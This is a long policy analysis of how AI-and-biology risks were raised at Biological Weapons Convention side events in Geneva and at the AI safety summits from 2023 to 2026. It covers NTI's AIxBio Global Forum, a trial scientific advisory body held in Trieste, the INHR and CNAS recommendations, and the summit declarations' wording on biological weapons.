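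The official timetable is a more likely explanation than a loss of interest in AI, since both organisations held events on AI and biology in Paris two months later. Johns Hopkins spoke about international cooperation on 9 December, the day the Working Group had set aside for that topic, and about DNA screening on the day for science and technology. NTI's session on the essays fell on a day for compliance and verification. Delegates with a full timetable have more reason to attend a lunchtime event on a topic they are negotiating that afternoon.

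This was sensible, but it meant that the two best-known organisers discussed AI and treaty business separately, each with the people who already worked on it. If the purpose was to bring each community's concerns to the other, they did little to achieve it at that session.

The result also depends on what counts as an AI event. Under a looser definition, the Johns Hopkins session on DNA screening, a safeguard against AI-designed pathogens, would also count, bringing the total to three. The Meeting of States Parties the following week had four more side events, one of which, "Back to the Convention", was about AI. AiXist co-organised another, but UNODA's description of it is entirely about a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

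### The count in 2025 and 2026

UNODA's pages list side events for three later meetings. For the December 2025 Working Group session, UN schedule entries and organisers' pages give only a partial count.

| Meeting | Side events | Naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group, December 2024 | 20 | 2 |
| Meeting of States Parties, December 2024 | 4 | 1 |
| Working Group, December 2025 | At least 9 | 4 |
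| Meeting of States Parties, December 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| Working Group, February 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| Working Group, August 2026 | 12 | 3 |

Excluding the partial count, AI's share rose from 3 of 24 events in 2024 to 5 of 15. These numbers are small, and the United States organised or co-organised three of the five. Without those three, the later share would be 2 of 12, not much higher than in 2024.

The partial count suggests more interest outside governments, but it is less reliable. Five of the known events were not about AI. ISTC (2025), a science centre in Kazakhstan, describes one on a biosafety plan that came out of a conference in Almaty, and NTS Centre (2025), a research group in Singapore, describes one on biosecurity in the Asia-Pacific. United Nations schedule entries list the other three: *African Conference on the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), *The BWC at 50* (2025) and *Diverse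 & Inclusive Engagement to Strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). If there were many more events that were not about AI, AI's share that week was well below four in nine.

UNODA's page for the session of 7–11 December 2026 lists no side events, but UNODA probably wrote it before organisers had applied, since the page also has a notice that registration will open soon.

### Nonprofit events from August 2025

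NTI returned to the topic of AI at a session in Geneva on 13 August 2025. It presented a statement in which members of its AIxBio Global Forum asked governments, industry, scientists and funders to act on the risks. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) lists three panellists: Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Nikki Teran of Emerging Technology Solutions and Brian Tse of Concordia AI.

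The date was good because it was the first of the Working Group's two days on science and technology. Tse had spoken to ministers at the Seoul summit fifteen months earlier. Both of NTI's notices predate the session, so they do not show whether Tse repeated the Seoul proposal for red lines or how delegates responded. NTI's other side event that month, on 19 August, was again about transparency, according to NTI (2025).

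The December 2025 session had more on AI than any other on record, with events on three consecutive days. INHR held a 45-minute event on the last day of the session, 12 December, to launch recommendations to governments from a dialogue among experts. The flyer, INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025), lists Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University, Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins and R. S. Panwar of the United Service Institution of India, with Eric Richardson, INHR's head, as moderator.

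INHR brought together a wider range of nationalities than most organisers could. Its co-sponsors included Chinese, Indian and American institutions, and Russian experts had contributed to the recommendations. Their involvement could matter because Russia was one of the two delegations raising objections at the meeting, although it did not commit the Russian government to anything.

The United Nations' entries for two other AI sessions that week name no organiser or speakers. "AIxBio Tools and Biological Weapons: Recent Research on Risks and Mitigations" took place on 10 December at 9:00, in person and online, according to *AIxBio Tools and Biological Weapons* (2025). *AI and the BWC* (2025) lists a 45-minute session the next morning. The term "AIxBio" is weak evidence that a nonprofit ran the first session, since it is mostly nonprofits that use it.

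### AI developers in Geneva

The Simon Institute's briefing on 20 August 2026 is the earliest of these events whose listed speakers include staff of AI developers: Sam Arnett of OpenAI, Justin Taylor of Anthropic and Xu Jia of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins was also listed.

According to UNODA's notice, the event would cover what current systems can and cannot do, how fast that is changing and "what the evidence does and does not yet support". Delegates would then discuss how governments and the Convention might respond. The event had 45 minutes before the official session opened at 10:00, so each speaker can have had only a few minutes. But delegates could question American and Chinese developers directly, which they had seldom been able to do in that building.

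The developers' staff know more than anyone else about their companies' unreleased models and internal tests, but they were not impartial, because their employers have an interest in how governments regulate them. The panel included competing developers from two countries and a public health specialist, which may have reduced this bias a little.

No AI safety institute appears among the organisers or named speakers of any of these events. The absence of Britain's institute is surprising, because it is one of the largest and Britain co-organised two of the events. The closest to an institute representative was Friederike Grosse-Holz of the AI Safety Unit in the European Commission's AI Office, who took part in an online briefing. NTI and RAND had designed their Paris workshop around the institutes, so the people they aimed to influence were largely missing from the Geneva programme.

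### Events run by governments

Britain and the Harvard Sussex Program, a long-running academic programme on chemical and biological weapons, held "Back to the Convention" on 17 December 2024. The event began with the treaty's older problems and then turned to how AI might affect them. The speakers were J. Moon of the University of Sussex, L. Sundaram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Sarah Telford, a British disarmament diplomat. They presented a way to sort concerns about AI and match each to something the Convention's members already do. This probably helped delegates who might wonder why AI concerned them more than another list of dangers would have.

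Telford also opened a session that the British foreign ministry held on 11 December 2025 with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It was mostly about using technology to carry out the treaty. Miranda Smith of SIPRI presented research on how AI, robotics, data analysis and distributed ledgers (shared records that no single party controls) might help. SIPRI had published case studies on overseeing high-containment laboratories and on export controls. The panel also discussed how countries could adopt such tools without creating new risks or leaving poorer countries behind.

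The American events had a similar emphasis. "BWC Industry and AI", on 12 February 2026, was the only side event UNODA lists for that session. The State Department invited unnamed "experts from industry" to discuss how AI could improve the Convention and how to manage AI's risks. The notice does not specify which industry, so AI companies may have come to Geneva six months before the Simon Institute's briefing. The event the United States held with Germany on 19 August 2026 covered practical near-term uses of AI and what might be possible with more mature models and better data.

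Four of the five events that governments organised or co-organised therefore presented AI largely as a tool for the Convention, while the nonprofits mostly presented it as a danger. Delegates who went to both kinds of event would have heard two different cases for putting AI on the agenda. Countries that dislike controls on technology would have to concede less to accept the governments' case.

### Events run by UN bodies

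The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran two online briefings on AI with the Convention's Implementation Support Unit. They were not strictly side events, because one took place twelve days before the official sessions and the other four days before. Both were held at the same hour as the Geneva lunch slot, though, and Clarissa Rios Rojas of the support unit moderated them.

The briefing on 26 November 2025 covered biological design tools. According to UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025), the speakers were Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, Geoffrey Otim of SynBio Africa and Yensi Flores Bueso of University College Cork. They discussed what the tools could do and how they might be misused, made recommendations and took questions.

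The briefing of 5 February 2026 covered general-purpose models. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Grosse-Holz, Tse, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute and Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge. UNIDIR asked them to pair each problem with a practical way forward, and to consider how to reduce the risks while protecting peaceful uses of biology. The second request reflects Article X of the convention, which organisers at the AI summits seldom had to consider.

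These briefings gave nonprofits another way to reach delegates, without applying for a room or paying for flights. Seven of the eight speakers came from a think tank, an advocacy group, a university or a similar organisation. UNIDIR and the support unit also had a standing with delegates that would take an outside group years to build.

UNODA's simulation with AI Safety Asia on 17 August 2026 was the most hands-on of the sixteen events. Participants worked in teams to manage an outbreak with incomplete information and competing priorities, then discussed how the exercise related to current debates in the Convention. The organisers required no technical background, but places were limited.

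Speakers also discussed AI at a UNIDIR session on 21 August 2026, although the session's description does not mention it. UNIDIR (2026) reported that speakers presented RAND's Risk Index Observatory, which grades biological AI tools by risk so that governments can monitor the riskiest ones without restricting all of them. Researchers in Hamburg presented early work on monitoring factories that grow bacteria. Their AI model learns a strain's normal "fingerprint" and checks for deviations, which could mean that someone has swapped the strain for one that makes something harmful. An inspector might be able to use such a system without seeing a company's trade secrets.

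### Speakers who appeared in both settings

At least nine people were on the programme both at or beside an AI summit and at an event for Convention delegates.

| Speaker | At or beside an AI summit | With Convention delegates |
|---|---|---|
| James Diggans, Twist Bioscience | London, 2023 | Johns Hopkins and NTI events, December 2024 |
| Brian Tse, Concordia AI | Seoul, 2024 (ministers' session) | NTI event, August 2025; UNIDIR briefing, February 2026 |
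| Jaime Yassif, NTI | Paris, 2025 | Two NTI events, December 2024 |
| Tom Inglesby, Johns Hopkins | Paris, 2025 | INTERPOL and WHO event, December 2024; two events, August 2026 |
| Anita Cicero, Johns Hopkins | Paris, 2025 | INHR event, December 2025 |
| Friederike Grosse-Holz, EU AI Office | Paris, 2025 | UNIDIR briefing, February 2026 |
| Eric Richardson, INHR | New Delhi, 2026 | INHR event, December 2025 |
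| R. S. Panwar, United Service Institution of India | New Delhi, 2026 | INHR event, December 2025 |
| P. T. Nhean, AI Safety Asia | New Delhi, 2026 | UNODA simulation, August 2026 |

The overlap is mostly among the organisers and their regular guests. Grosse-Holz, who works on AI regulation, is the only serving official of the nine. None of the programmes lists a disarmament diplomat speaking beside an AI summit. Some of the Geneva appearances had little to do with AI. Diggans spoke there about DNA screening and transparency, and Inglesby's December 2024 panel was about lists of dangerous pathogens.

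Few documents seem to have featured at both AI summits and Biological Weapons Convention meetings. NTI's 2023 report did, but the proceedings of the Paris workshop do not appear in the description of any listed event. Their lead author, Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, spoke at a RAND event in Geneva on 21 August 2026, but its advertised subject was an exercise on detecting biological attacks and identifying who was responsible. INHR's recommendations may also have been presented in New Delhi, since Richardson and Panwar were due to speak there ten weeks after the Geneva launch.

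### What the schedules can show

A listing is good evidence that someone applied for a room and that the office-holders approved the event, but weaker evidence of who spoke. Three of the five speakers listed for the IBBIS and CEPI session, including former NATO head Jens Stoltenberg, had only been invited when the organisers submitted the details. The room can also be uncertain. UNODA listed the American event of December 2025 in the Tempus building, but the United States' flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists Room V.

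The UN's online schedule has less detail than UNODA's pages. Its entries for three of the AI sessions, the United Nations' *BWC* (2024), *Technological Opportunities for the Biological Weapons Prohibitions Regime* (2025) and *BWC Industry and AI* (2026), do not name the organisers. The organisers' names come from UNODA and, for the 2025 session, from SIPRI. The United Nations' *BWC Working Group, Sixth session* (2025) gives only the title "Side events" for a three-hour booking on 12 August 2025.

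Organisers rarely publish attendance figures, but the InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC* (2024) reports 26 people in the room and more than 50 online for the session of 11 December 2024. Those in the room came from countries including Australia, China, India, Pakistan and Türkiye, and representatives of Iran and Pakistan were among those who asked questions. The 26 people in the room were far fewer than the 100 or more government participants that Guthrie described in 2007, and some may not have been diplomats. But questions from Iran, which later objected to parts of the Working Group's draft, may have mattered more to the organisers than a larger audience.

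Attendance was probably lower because NTI was holding its session on disincentives in another room at the same hour. A year later, "AI and the BWC" clashed with an event on the treaty's fiftieth anniversary, and the Simon Institute's briefing clashed with one on biosafety workforces. A delegation with one or two people in Geneva could attend only some of these events. Its choices would be better evidence of its interest in AI than the programme is, but nobody has published attendance lists that would show them.

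## Working groups, expert statements and a trial advisory body that ran between the meetings

Three side events in Geneva presented work that had been going on elsewhere for a year or more. NTI brought a statement from its AIxBio Global Forum, the InterAcademy Partnership reported on a trial of a scientific advisory body, and INHR launched recommendations from a group it ran with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A lunchtime session leaves time for little more than a summary, so these much longer projects had a better chance of getting AI and arms-control specialists to understand each other.

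### The AIxBio Global Forum

The Forum came out of the first recommendation in NTI's 2023 report. NTI met specialists in synthetic biology, machine learning and security policy on 11 January 2024 to plan it, and held the founding meeting online that April with more than 25 participants. They included AI company staff, biosecurity experts and people from multilateral institutions that NTI did not name. The Forum aimed to develop a shared view of the risks, draw up a research agenda for safeguards and promote national and international rules.

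*AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024), an NTI white paper on what sort of body the Forum should be, compares seven existing organisations, from the World Economic Forum to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. NTI chose to start with an independent body, partly for speed, since the aviation agency takes about two years to develop a standard. However, NTI noted that IBBIS, which has a similar structure, might have limited reach without official ties to the UN. The Forum could later join a UN agency, merge with an AI organisation, or stay independent and work with a growing group of willing countries. NTI thought the last option was the most feasible for the time being, because governments were unlikely to agree on a new UN body for AI.

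The white paper does not mention the Biological Weapons Convention, although NTI had probably presented its report to Convention delegates the previous December. NTI wanted the Forum to have its own staff and legal independence within two to three years, or by mid-2027. In August 2026 NTI was still convening its working groups.

The Forum has more than 25 members, and NTI's web page *AIxBio Global Forum* names the 19 who wanted to be listed. They include Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, Sella Nevo of RAND and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. NTI says the members include policymakers, but it lists none of the 19 as affiliated with a ministry or diplomatic mission. The closest is Nicole Wheeler, who by then worked at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. NTI writes that the Forum's statements "carry the full weight of international consideration", which overstates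 the standing of a group without a mandate from any government.

Two working groups, with more than 50 experts between them, first met online in autumn 2024. One dealt with safeguards for biological design tools. Companies that make DNA usually compare an order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, but a tool might design something harmful that does not resemble any of them. The group discussed having design tools record how a customer had used them, so that a DNA company could check the record before filling the order. According to NTI, the group also noted that screening would eventually have to predict from a protein's shape or function whether it was harmful, and that this needed more research. By the time of the New Delhi summit, NTI was testing a system similar to the first idea.

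The other working group covered new developments, risk assessment and model testing. The Forum's main publications in 2026 have been two "horizon scans", or surveys of recent technical progress. The spring edition reported that biological tools were making steady, incremental improvements and that coding agents were making computational biology easier.

### The working group on testing

In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI described another group, for organisations that test what AI models can do in biology. NTI was bringing in testers from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, who had had little technical contact with one another. This is probably the Forum's most useful project for AI safety institutes and companies, because an if–then threshold only works if two testers get comparable results from the same model, and the Paris workshop left that problem open.

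Scores from different tests of an AI model often may not be comparable. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) gives the example of setting a model to "high" reasoning effort instead of "max", which can change its score, though testers do not always report the setting. The result can also depend on which tools the model can use, which safeguards are left on and how testers mark the answers. A government might then conclude that a model had become safer when only the test had changed.

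The overview also separates three types of study that policymakers easily confuse:

- Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs set tasks.
- Safeguard evaluations test whether controls stop it from giving harmful help.
- Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who do not.

SecureBio's virology test was a capability evaluation, and the trial with novices was an uplift study. A model can do very well on a capability evaluation but make little difference in an uplift study if what novices lack is practice with laboratory equipment. According to the overview, none of these studies measures biological risk directly. Measuring that risk also requires specifying who the attacker is, what that person cannot yet do, and whether the AI would remove the obstacle.

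The group plans a common reporting template and an exercise in which all participants decide how to respond to the same test result. If they decide differently, the exercise should show whether they disagree about the evidence, the likely attacker or the level of risk they will accept. NTI chooses participants by invitation, keeps the membership list secret and lets members discuss only public information. The group will not test or certify any model. These rules make it easier for Chinese and American testers to take part, but they exclude the companies' unpublished results, which may be the most informative.

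### What the Forum's statement asks for

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) had 40 signatories in July 2025, and the list on NTI's website later grew to 43. The signatories, who signed as individuals, included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the geneticist George Church, Anjali Gopal of Anthropic and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand.

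Most of the text describes the danger. The signatories expected AI to make biological attacks easier and potentially more harmful. They thought it could also weaken defences, for instance by helping someone evade DNA screening or disease surveillance. They wrote that AI-designed pathogens worse than those in nature could be feasible "within the next few years" without sufficient safeguards, though they called the timing uncertain. They also worried about AI agents that plan experiments and are starting to control laboratory equipment.

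The signatories make their request in one sentence near the end, calling on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance, technical safeguards and "other approaches". They do not divide the work among these groups, set a deadline, or specify which models need safeguards or how strong those should be. They do not mention the Convention, although NTI took the statement to Geneva a month later.

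NTI's announcement of the statement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, contains more specific requests from NTI that the signatories did not sign. NTI wants governments and private funders to pay for research on safeguards. It also wants biology funders to consider biosecurity when they award grants, and governments to encourage good practice through guidance, regulation or money once experts have identified it. NTI calls on industry and scientists as well at the start of the announcement, but it addresses none of its recommendations to AI companies, which decide what to release and with what safeguards.

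The vagueness probably helped attract signatures from people with different employers and governments. Even so, six of the Forum's 19 listed members, including Griffin and Nevo, are missing from the web version of NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. They may have joined the Forum later, or their employers may discourage staff from signing public statements, so their absence is not evidence that they disagreed.

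### The trial of a scientific advisory body

The InterAcademy Partnership worked with the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how a scientific advisory body for the Convention might operate. Many delegations had come to expect a "hybrid" body, in which a larger group open to experts from any State Party would help identify questions and a small committee would study them in depth. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) describes how the academies tried out this design with AI as the sample topic.

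An online meeting on 14 November 2023 served as a trial of the larger part of the proposed body. The academies ran the same agenda twice that day to suit different time zones, and more than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The meeting was by invitation only, although the real body would be open to all States Parties.

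The small committee met in Trieste, Italy, on 26–28 February 2024 (27–28 February according to the technical report). The academies invited 38 participants from 32 countries, along with 20 online observers. They found candidates through national academies and suggestions from States Parties, and tried to balance regions, sexes and career stages. Participants' name tags left out their countries, as a reminder that they spoke for themselves.

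Some participants in Trieste had links to the real negotiations. Peter Ahabwe of Uganda, one of the vice-chairs, has also served as a Friend of the Chair in the Working Group. Kayhan Azadmanesh of the Pasteur Institute of Iran was a rapporteur, and Iran later objected to parts of the Working Group's draft. Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, acted as scientific adviser and drafted the report overnight. The organisers estimated that a real advisory body would need about a month to draft one.

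### What the experts in Trieste concluded about AI

The InterAcademy Partnership's 2024 technical report, *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation*, singles out protein design as immediately relevant to the Convention. Someone could misuse a tool for designing drugs to design toxins, or infectious proteins such as prions. But participants noted that AI produces only digital designs, and that making a weapon still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled staff. They knew of no reported attempt to make a weapon with AI. Some worried that attention to AI might distract governments from older pathogens, which could be easier for an attacker to obtain and use.

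Part of the report is already out of date. Participants thought that protein design tools could not yet handle anything as complex as a virus, but in August 2026 the Working Group's chair cited reports that people had used AI to design new viruses. The participants had expected some of the limits to ease, and suggested that a future advisory body make AI a standing agenda item.

They also discussed what AI could do for the treaty, such as screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and summarising the yearly reports that countries file. On international cooperation, they thought AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to share, but could also widen it, because using the tools well takes money and expertise. According to the report, these views conflicted because the discussion of the benefit had left out the cost of running the tools.

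Several ideas had support, though participants did not try to agree on recommendations. These ideas included a primer for States Parties on what AI tools can and cannot do with biological data, and a temporary group of virologists, biochemists and AI specialists to look more closely at protein design.

### How much the trial proved about procedure

The organisers concluded that the hybrid was feasible and useful, with the larger part identifying topics and the smaller part analysing them. They advised States Parties to decide how to choose members and topics before setting up a real body, and how to protect confidential information without working in secret. They called the trial "compelling evidence" for such a body.

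That conclusion is too strong, because the organisers were judging their own exercise and had no single-part body to compare it with. By their own account, the breakout groups in Trieste raised many of the same issues as the larger online meeting, so the online meeting may not have narrowed the subject much. The organisers also wanted to learn how an advisory body would choose its topics and experts, but they chose both themselves. In a real body, governments would probably argue over these choices.

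The experts at the Trieste trial made no recommendations, so they could list opposing views side by side and accept the result as an accurate record. A real advisory body would sometimes have to give an answer, which is the hardest part of advising. At a UNIDIR event in 2026, speakers with experience of other scientific advisory boards suggested that openly recording dissent in the final report can be more useful than forcing agreement, but the Trieste meeting could not test this.

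The trial showed that scientists from 32 countries, including Iran and the United States, could discuss AI and the Convention and agree on a record within days. It could not establish whether their governments would agree to set up the advisory body, pay for it or listen to it. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, the academies presented the results in Geneva that December alongside Ljupco Gjorgjinski, then a Friend of the Chair, who spoke in favour of an advisory body.

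### The INHR and CNAS recommendations

INHR and CNAS already ran an unofficial dialogue on the safety of military AI, with participants from 13 countries, including China, Russia, India and the United States. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports on a meeting in Thailand that month between American and Chinese experts with close government ties, which was very likely part of the same dialogue. ("Track 2" means talks outside official channels.) At about the same time, the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva.

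During 2025 the working group consulted experts at the AI for Good summit and the Convention in Geneva, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang opened the Shanghai conference, China's main AI event, that year. The conference has also become a place for policy dialogues and side events, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), so the group could meet Chinese specialists there who might never attend a disarmament meeting.

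INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) contains 20 points, limited to risks that could have global consequences. Many will be familiar from the Paris workshop and NTI's reports, such as screening DNA orders and testing models before release, but some go further or add detail:

- Governments should encourage investors and other private companies to train AI startups in biosecurity as a condition of funding them.
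- Governments should be able to test models themselves, without making anything dangerous in a laboratory to check the result.
- Testers should look at models, robots and other tools working together, as well as at each model separately.
- DNA screening rules should also cover manufacturers of desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.
- Each country should name an official contact point on AI and biology for other governments.

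INHR asks governments to weigh the benefits and risks of open-source models and to consider when regulation might be appropriate, for example to limit access to models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. It also asks them only to "consider" whether mandates for industry would be useful. INHR is firmer on many other points, such as telling governments to require regular safety tests or establish DNA screening policies. The cautious wording is probably easier for Chinese, Indian and American institutions to endorse together, but it also lets a government claim to have followed those points after doing very little.

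Only point 17 concerns the Convention. It recommends that governments strengthen the treaty by considering a "process or mechanism" for expert advice on AI and other new technologies. States Parties had already agreed in 2022 to work towards a science and technology mechanism, so the recommendation goes no further than that commitment. But it cites AI as a reason to complete that work, and it comes from a group that included experts on military AI.

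INHR says that members of the working group took part as individuals and that the recommendations "do not necessarily reflect the views of all participants". CNAS staff helped draft the recommendations, but CNAS does not endorse documents as an institution. Founders Pledge, a charity, funded the work through its support for the dialogue on military AI.

The version on the UN's website has 14 endorsers, including INHR itself, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and St Petersburg State University. Another copy, INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, adds Pour Demain and AI Safety Asia but leaves out St Petersburg State University, the only Russian endorser. Both copies contain the same 20 points, and INHR doesn't explain the difference in endorsers. If that copy is the later one, the list no longer has a Russian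 endorser, which was part of what made it unusual.

### How the three projects compare

| | AIxBio Global Forum | Trial advisory body | INHR and CNAS group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants | NTI, with advice from experts | The academies, partly from States Parties' suggestions | The INHR and CNAS dialogue |
| Part played by governments | No ministry officials or diplomats among the named members | Diplomats observed, and staff of government laboratories took part | Members took part as individuals |
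| What officials received | A statement describing the risks | One report on AI and one on procedure | 20 recommendations |
| Place of the Convention | Absent from the statement | The subject of the whole exercise | One recommendation |

Some people took part in more than one project. Wheeler co-wrote NTI's 2023 report, presented it in Trieste and belongs to the Forum. Maria Espona of Argentina, a rapporteur in Trieste, is also a member, as are Zhang Weiwen and R. S. Panwar, who helped INHR launch its recommendations. The three projects reached some of the same conclusions, for instance that design tools need attention, partly because they consulted the same experts.

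The trial in Trieste did the most to put AI in terms that Convention delegates could use. The organisers asked how AI might help or harm international cooperation and then security, the two sides of the old argument over Article X. Participants also discussed a problem specific to the treaty, that inspectors can recognise a missile as part of a weapon but not software that someone might use to design a weapon. The report contains less that an AI company could act on.

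INHR came closest to working in both directions, since its group consulted people at AI conferences as well as at the Convention, and its recommendations cover both model testing and the treaty. The glossary it added shows how difficult it can be to translate between the two fields. In Convention meetings, "biosecurity" usually means keeping control of pathogens, toxins and related materials. INHR starts from a similar World Health Organization definition, then extends the word to the protection of AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It extends "biosafety" to cover errors such as a chatbot's invented facts. AI developers may find this helpful, but longtime delegates could easily misunderstand the words when they are used in the new senses.

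## What the AI summits' official texts say about biological weapons

Only one agreement from the first four AI summits mentions biological weapons, and it also mentions the Biological Weapons Convention. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted it in Seoul in May 2024. The declarations from the two summits since then do not mention biology.

| Document | Who issued or adopted it | Words on biology | Convention mentioned | Level of uptake |
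|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope paper, September 2023 | UK government | "biological or cyber-attacks" | No | Similar to a working paper |
| Summit programme, October 2023 | UK government | "biosecurity" | No | Scheduled session |
| Summary of the misuse roundtable, November 2023 | UK government, as summit chair | "biological or chemical weapons" | No | Record of a scheduled session |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "biotechnology" | No | Adopted text |
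| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | No | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | None | No | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "chemical or biological weapons" | Yes | Adopted text |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | No | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | No | None |

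A host can write a scope paper alone, but every signatory has to accept a declaration, so the same word counts for more in a declaration. The wording is good evidence of what governments were willing to put in writing together, but it doesn't show who asked for a phrase, what ministers discussed in private or what officials did afterward.

### Bletchley

The UK government published *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the first summit, on 25 September 2023 and last revised it on 31 October. The paper concentrates on two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Its first example of misuse is someone "aided by new AI capabilities in biological or cyber-attacks". It leaves bias, misinformation and job losses to existing international processes, citing work at the OECD and the Council of Europe. By the same reasoning it might have cited the Biological Weapons Convention, which had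 dealt with biological weapons for nearly fifty years, but it does not mention the Convention.

The paper also lists four official events before the summit, whose results were meant to inform the planning. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, hosted one on 25 October about AI safety risks across scientific disciplines. This gave scientists an official way to contribute, which speakers at the AI Fringe the following week did not have. The summit was limited to around 100 participants.

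François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, chaired the roundtable on misuse. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of the chairs' summaries, systems such as GPT-4 made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to do harm, including by designing biological or chemical weapons. The summary predicted that the risk would grow and called for governments to add to AI companies' safeguards, especially through testing. It committed nobody, because Britain published it as chair of the summit and not as government policy.

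Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later spoke at the Johns Hopkins session in Paris, chaired another roundtable, which considered what the international community should do. His summary suggests taking the work forward "in a range of multilateral fora" but does not name any.

The wording became vaguer once 28 countries and the EU had to agree on it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says the signatories are "especially concerned" about risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, but it does not mention weapons. "Biotechnology" can cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and it may have been easier for a large group that included China to accept. The signatories also promised several times to work through existing international forums, but did not name any.

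The declaration covered both the most capable general-purpose models and "specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. The second category would include a biological design tool if it were dangerous enough. The texts from Seoul were less clear about such tools, and the companies' commitments left them out.

### Seoul

Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. The declaration gives innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety, and does not mention biology. The ministers' statement the next day was longer and much more specific. Both texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

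The ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They affirmed that it was still important to act consistently with international law, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, human rights law and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires countries to keep such weapons out of the hands of non-state actors.

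The Seoul statement is as close as any summit has come to the Geneva talks, though not very close. The ministers restated existing obligations and gave the Convention's members nothing new to do. They didn't ask the Working Group to consider AI, for instance, or offer it test results from their safety institutes. They also wrote only about non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, whereas the Convention is mainly a promise by governments about their own conduct. The statement therefore offers little to a delegate who worries about another country's secret programme.

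China sent officials to Seoul and took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI policy, China also declined to sign the Seoul Declaration, although it had signed at Bletchley and would sign again in Paris. Russia and Iran, the main objectors in Geneva, did not sign the ministers' statement either.

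Seoul was also the only summit with no known biosecurity side event, so this wording can't be attributed to one.

### The pledge on thresholds

At the Seoul summit, governments made one pledge about risk thresholds and companies made another. Both were due by the Paris summit, less than nine months later.

The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify when an advanced model would pose a severe risk without safeguards, and to define the abilities that could create such a risk. The two main examples in their statement were help with chemical or biological weapons and a model's ability to evade human oversight. They set themselves "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

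The UK government described this more boldly in its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". But the ministers had written only that they planned to identify thresholds, which officials could have done by circulating a discussion paper. They did not promise to adopt the same thresholds.

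The companies' promise was firmer. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online collection of AI policy documents, lists sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Each would:

- publish a safety framework, with thresholds for intolerable risk, before the Paris summit
- explain how it had chosen the thresholds and give specific examples
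- check whether its models had crossed them, or were close to doing so
- decide not to develop or release a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below them

The companies did not mention biology, but they accepted that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements their home governments had joined. For companies based in the United States, China or France, that could include the Biological Weapons Convention. The link is indirect, though, and a company could satisfy the rest of the text without consulting the treaty.

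The commitments apply only to general-purpose models, so they don't cover specialised tools for designing proteins or viral sequences, even if those tools are more useful to a trained biologist than a chatbot. NTI and others had been asking for safeguards on these tools since 2023.

### What governments delivered

As the Paris summit approached, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wanted it to "kick off" the work on international thresholds. Its *AI risk thresholds* proposed that each country formally commit to helping develop them. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, argued in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the summits' credibility depended on keeping the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. It asked in particular for progress reports on the companies' frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and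 the network of safety institutes, but did not include the governments' own thresholds in that list.

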